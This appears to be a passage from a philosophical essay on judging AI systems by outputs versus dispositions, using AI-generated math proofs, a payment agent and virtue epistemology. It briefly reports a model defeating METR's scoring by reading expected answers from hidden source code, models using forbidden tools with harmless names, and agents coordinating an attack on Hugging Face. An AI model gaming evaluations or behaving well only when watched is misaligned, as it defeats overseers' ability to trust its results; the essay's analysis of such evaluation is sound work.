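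The critics should also concede that virtue seems to require some ability. A man may sincerely want to comfort his friends but say the wrong thing every time. If his visits always leave them feeling worse, we would hesitate to call him a kind friend. Zagzebski's own definition of a virtue requires both the right motive and reliable success in achieving the virtue's end, so on her account good intentions alone are not enough.

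Luck complicates that requirement. A woman's sensible, kindly advice may turn out badly through no fault of hers, and one such failure should not count against her kindness. The requirement is more plausible if it concerns how well she judges, over many occasions, what is likely to help, rather than whether each attempt succeeds. This is close to Alexander's standard for doctors, except that her reason for trying to help also matters.

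Whether virtue is a skill therefore depends on what a skill includes. If a skill is only an ability, the poisoner may be as skilled as the doctor, and virtue is something more. If a skill also includes commitment to a good end, virtue may well be a skill, but ability alone does not show that a person has it.

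## When can an AI system's outputs be judged apart from what produced them?

Readers who can check every step of a mathematical proof don't need to know anything about its author. If each step follows from the ones before it, the theorem is true, even if the author was guessing or only wanted money.

Software can check a proof written in a suitable programming language, such as Lean. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician imagines getting a letter containing a proof from a stranger in southern India. Finding out whether the proof was brilliant or nonsense would take hours of careful reading, but a program could check the logic if the stranger had written it in computer syntax.

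The proof-checking program has to work, and the theorem has to be stated correctly. If somebody wants a result about all triangles but states it in Lean only for right-angled ones, even a flawless proof won't establish what they wanted. But an expert can usually check a statement much faster than a proof, and neither requirement depends on whether the proof's author is skilled or honest.

### The 722 manuscripts

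In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. For the rest, readers had to check the argument themselves or trust the model.

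OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised fourteen others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's own audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

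Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried about the proofs without Lean verification. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

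Who wrote a proof can affect whether anyone checks it, even though it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct. Review is slow, so experts have to choose what to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him.

Even a valid Lean proof may not show that the informal argument it was meant to translate is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the resulting proof.

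Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's best-known result, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow. One step in the written paper requires a function to have four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five, so the Lean version proves something weaker by a different calculation. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

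Sometimes the output is not available to judge. OpenAI says that its model has proved that Yang-Mills theory, which underpins much of modern physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the committee releases the proof, nobody else can check it, and they have to rely on OpenAI's word.

### How much the maker matters

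The effect of the maker's reliability depends on how good the check is. Suppose a model gets a share e of its proofs wrong, and a reviewer accepts every correct proof but also accepts a share s of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted proof is wrong is then

es / (es + 1 − e).

The model's error rate affects the reliability of the accepted proofs only if the reviewer misses some errors. If the reviewer misses a fifth of the wrong proofs and the model gets 5% of its proofs wrong, about 1% of the accepted proofs are wrong. If the model gets half its proofs wrong, the figure is about 17%. If the reviewer catches every error, none of the accepted proofs are wrong, however bad the model is.

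Knowing about a model's failed attempts would help readers estimate how capable it is and how far to trust its unverified work, though it wouldn't affect whether a verified theorem is true. OpenAI's model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and Sutherland wants the company to publish the ones it failed to solve. Willison (2026) had noticed the same omission in August, when OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs but no count of unsuccessful attempts.

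The formula treats s as a property of the reviewer, but it can also depend on the maker. A fluent writer's mistakes are harder to spot than a clumsy writer's, and a dishonest programmer may look for a way to hide malicious code from the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol defeated the automatic scoring METR was using to check it by finding the expected answer in hidden source code. Proof assistants are useful partly because they are hard to fool in this way.

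### An agent with access to the accounts

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its invoices, about 40 a day. The agent's first payment goes to the right supplier for the right amount. That payment is correct whatever caused it, just as a valid proof is. But the company has to decide whether to leave the agent in charge of the next 10,000 payments, about a year's work. By the calculation used earlier for clean runs, one correct payment rules out only a failure rate above 95%.

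The company could have someone check every payment before the money leaves the account. Each payment could then be judged on its own, like a manuscript sent to a reviewer, and the agent's character would matter less. But the checker might do most of the work the agent was meant to save. Some payments are also hard to judge individually. Ten modest invoices from ten suppliers may each look normal even if the same fraudster owns all ten.

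Checking an output is also much less useful if the output has already done damage. OpenAI could withdraw three manuscripts after a day, with some embarrassment, but a company that has paid a fraudster may never get its money back.

### Right, skilful, and right because skilful

In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), the philosopher Ernest Sosa distinguishes three ways in which an archer's shot can be good. It is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it hits the target because of that skill. Suppose a gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second gust blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit, but it isn't apt, because it hit the target by luck. Sosa uses the distinction to explain why a belief that is true by luck isn't knowledge.

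The same distinction applies to an agent that receives a forged invoice. In each of these cases, the company keeps its money.

| What happens | Accurate | Skilful | Apt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file won't open, so the agent skips the invoice | Yes | No | No |
| The agent spots the wrong bank details and tries to block the payment, but the block fails and a bank outage stops the payment anyway | Yes | Yes | No |
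| The agent spots the wrong bank details and blocks the payment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The accounts look the same each time, but only the apt response gives the company much reason to expect that the next forgery will go unpaid.

An apt response may still depend on conditions that could easily change. Sosa accepts that a shot can be apt even if a gust might easily have spoiled it. Similarly, an agent that catches forgeries by comparing bank details with the supplier's record will miss one if the forger has also altered the record.

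Aptness also doesn't depend on whether the goal is good, since an assassin's shot can be apt. An agent could expertly block the forged invoice only because a manager was watching. To learn about the agent's conduct, an evaluator needs to know what both its skill and its inclination to use that skill depend on.

### Outputs, tendencies or reasons

The argument for judging an AI system only by its outputs is convincing where they can be checked easily, thoroughly and before they do any harm. Outputs are what help or harm people, and a patient who gets the right dose recovers regardless of what happened inside the system that recommended it. Judging only outputs also avoids guesswork about internal processes that nobody understands well, and it lets people use a system they distrust, as mathematicians could use a verified proof by a known cheat. The argument doesn't help a company that can't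 check every payment.

Such a company needs to know the agent's behavioural tendencies, and one could argue that these are all it needs to know. If two agents would act identically in every possible situation, no customer could be better off with one than the other. Voudouris and colleagues add that evaluators can measure a disposition without understanding the mechanism behind it. For example, people knew glass was fragile long before they knew why.

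Nobody observes an agent in every possible situation. One agent might reject forged invoices because the bank details are wrong. Another might reject them because every forgery in the test came from an unfamiliar supplier. Both would have the same record until a forger impersonated a long-standing supplier, when only the first would reject the invoice.

That is a good argument that evaluators also need to know the reasons or internal causes behind an output. Haas and colleagues, a group led from Google DeepMind, apply a similar idea to ethics in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (2026). They define moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A chatbot that advises a man to tell his wife about a debt may have weighed her interests, or it may have reproduced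 the usual answer from an advice column.

Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling these apart the facsimile problem. They also point out that moral decisions involve many considerations, some relevant only in certain contexts, and that reasonable people and cultures disagree about the right answer. Their proposals include testing models on unfamiliar cases, which are less likely to have appeared in training, and on variations that change a detail. For instance, the advice should probably change if the man's wife is in intensive care, but it shouldn't change if the debt is in euros instead of pounds.

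These tests resemble Harding and Sharadin's test for whether a model is trying to add. They use a pattern of outputs as evidence about reasons. Haas and colleagues therefore agree with much of the case for measuring tendencies, but they object to judging a model by its answers to a set of familiar questions.

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine could acquire something like good habits and respond well to most situations, as a nice teenager does. But they deny that it could have practical wisdom, which Aristotle thought full virtue requires. Someone with practical wisdom can tell when to break a rule and what to do instead, and Groff and Symons hold that no rule or generalisation from examples can capture this ability.

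Groff and Symons give the example of a man who has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day but gets a chance to see the band Primus, a lifelong wish. An adolescent might insist that a promise is a promise, while a wiser person could see that it may be acceptable to break this one but not a more serious one. Groff and Symons doubt that machine learning could produce this judgement. A system trained on both fairness and respect for persons would need some way to determine which matters more in a given case, and if that came from further training, the same problem would arise again. They mention Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained to follow 19 rules, which could not decide between the rules when they conflicted.

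The argument draws a conclusion about what a system can learn from how it learns, without enough support. A doctor's judgement also comes largely from cases she has seen, without anyone giving her a master rule for ranking comfort against survival. A trained system need not contain a list of principles and a separate rule for choosing between them. Current chatbots can discuss the geraniums quite sensibly, but the facsimile problem makes that weak evidence of wisdom.

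Groff and Symons could reply that practical wisdom is a rational power that doesn't consist in any regular pattern of behaviour. If it were only a pattern, they say, it would be no more than something that "reliably identifies the correct course of action". But an evaluator wants to find that pattern, and a system that showed it might lack full virtue in their sense and still be safe to use.

Their paper compares right actions without wisdom to the cases made famous by the philosopher Edmund Gettier, in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. Similarly, a good habit can produce the right action in a situation that called for judgement. Evaluators can therefore learn little from a system's good conduct in routine cases about what it will do when two of its rules conflict.

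### Does extrapolation need dispositions?

Voudouris and colleagues argue that evaluators need to measure dispositions to predict behaviour in conditions they haven't tested or can't safely test. Opinion polls look like a counterexample. A pollster asks 1,000 random voters how they will vote and predicts the result without any theory of why people vote that way. An evaluator could similarly test an agent on a random sample of a company's invoices and estimate its error rate on the rest.

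This works, but it assumes that the agent will treat the remaining invoices as it would have treated them in the test. The evaluator is therefore relying on a disposition, meaning what the system would do under specified conditions, though she doesn't need a theory about it.

Now suppose every invoice in the sample was for less than £10,000 and the next is for £1 million. The sample alone no longer supports a prediction. The evaluator needs a reason to think the amount doesn't affect the error rate, or an estimate of its effect. Voudouris and colleagues would have her vary the amount and measure how the error rate changes.

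Even then, the trend could change beyond the range she has tested. A steel bar springs back after small loads, and a curve fitted only to those loads would not show how much load bends it permanently. Engineers can predict that load because they have tested similar bars to destruction and know something about steel. Voudouris and colleagues are right that measuring a disposition doesn't require knowing the mechanism, but such knowledge helps more the further an evaluator extrapolates.

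None of this requires the system to deserve moral credit. Ice deserves no credit for holding, but a woman deciding whether to walk across a frozen lake still needs to know how it responds to weight.

### Testing Aristotle's conditions

Aristotle's three conditions for acting virtuously were about a person who can deserve credit, but each has at least a partial counterpart that evaluators can test in a learned system.

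| Condition | What evaluators can test | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what one is doing | Whether outputs change with the relevant facts, and whether the system can identify the rule | Whether the system understands anything |
| Choosing the act for its own sake | Whether good conduct continues without rewards, graders or monitoring | Whether the system values the act, or makes choices at all |
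| Acting from a firm state | Whether conduct stays the same over repeated runs, under pressure and after further training | What happens in conditions that nobody has tried |

The condition about choice is the hardest to test. An evaluator can remove a reward to test whether the system behaves well only to get it. She can also remove monitoring to test whether the system behaves well only because it is watched, if it doesn't suspect that she is still watching. Ruling out these explanations doesn't show that the system chooses honesty for its own sake, because it may just have a firm habit from training. That habit may be enough for a company that wants its invoices paid correctly.

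Aristotle treated pleasure as a sign of character, but there is no accepted equivalent for AI systems. A chatbot may write that it is happy to help, but developers train chatbots to sound helpful, so this is poor evidence that it is happy.

### Is there a stable disposition to find?

Some philosophers doubt that even people have the firm states Aristotle described. Much of the dispute concerns an experiment that the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson published in 1973. They asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. Some were to talk about the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured stranger, and others about jobs for seminary graduates. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

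The experimenters had told some students that they were late, some that they were expected now and some that they had a few minutes to spare. Of the 40 students, 16 offered help.

| Hurry | Offered help | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| Medium | 10 of 22 | 45% |
| High | 1 of 10 | 10% |

The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference, and questionnaires about the students' religious outlook didn't predict who would stop.

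John Doris used this and similar experiments in *Lack of Character* (2002) to argue that few people have robust traits, such as compassion or honesty that they show across very different situations. If such traits were common, being a few minutes late shouldn't matter so much. Doris accepts that people have narrower traits, such as being reliably sociable at office parties but not elsewhere.

The experiment is limited. Its high-hurry group had only ten students, so the true rate of helping among hurried students could plausibly have been anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Darley and Batson suggested that these students may have felt torn, because the experimenter was depending on them to arrive. Each student faced the situation only once, so the results show that hurry affected the group, but not whether a particular student would have done the same thing next time.

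Defenders of virtue also reply that Aristotle never thought virtue was common. One student did stop despite being late, and perhaps he was compassionate. But this helps an employer or evaluator only if they can tell in advance who has the virtue.

Another reply is that traits predict behaviour better over many occasions than on one. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren tests of honesty, such as chances to cheat or steal. The average correlation between any two tests was only about 0.23. If r is the correlation between single tests, the expected correlation between the averages of two similar sets of k tests is

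kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.23 and ten tests in each set, this gives 0.75. A child's average over ten tests is therefore quite a good guide to her average over ten others. Doris answers that the average still doesn't tell us what the child will do on a particular occasion. That is a serious limitation when one act could do great harm. An agent's average honesty may predict how many small lies it will tell in a year but not whether it will lie about a serious security breach.

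The most useful reply for evaluators is that behaviour can vary widely between situations and still follow a stable pattern. A student who always stops to help when he has time and never does when he is late is predictable. This fits Voudouris and colleagues' view that a propensity is a curve. The situationist evidence is a stronger objection to summarising such a pattern in one word, such as "compassionate", than to the existence of the pattern.

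The effect of time pressure on behaviour is easier to study in AI systems than in people. Evaluators can run identical copies of a model from the same starting point thousands of times and vary only the time pressure, whereas Darley and Batson could surprise each student only once.

They may still find only a narrow trait of the kind Doris describes. The models that Sehwag and colleagues tested used forbidden tools more often when the tools had harmless names, so part of the models' apparent tendency to avoid harmful tools was a tendency to avoid alarming names. A developer who had tested only tools with alarming names could claim only that its model tends to avoid harmful tools with such names.

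### The glass and the box

A disposition also belongs to a particular system. Voudouris and colleagues point out that "the model" can mean the trained model alone, the model with a particular set of instructions, or a whole product with filters and other tools. These systems can have different dispositions. A fragile glass is still fragile inside a protective box, but the glass and box together are much harder to break.

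Suppose a trained model complies with 2% of a certain kind of harmful request, and a filter blocks 95% of those replies. The product then complies with 0.1%. A report that gave either figure without saying whether it described the model or the product would be misleading. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can run it without the filter, so the 2% matters. If customers can reach the model only through the product, the 0.1% is the better guide, as long as the filter works equally well on requests designed to get past it.

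Voudouris and colleagues think that every evaluation should cover the system people use, but that safety evaluations may also need to look more closely at the model underneath. The protections around a model can fail if someone attacks them hard enough. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with the software that normally blocks attacks switched off, so the results showed what that software would have to stop, but not how often it would succeed.

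Sometimes the evaluator has to include people as well. In an uplift test, a group tries to do something dangerous, such as hacking into a computer, with an AI system's help. The result depends on the group's skill, size and motivation, and on how much its members know about bypassing the system's safeguards. Voudouris and colleagues therefore think it is unclear whether the result describes the AI system or the people using it.

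A group of AI agents raises a similar problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been exchanging messages, so testing one copy on its own might not have revealed what the group would do.
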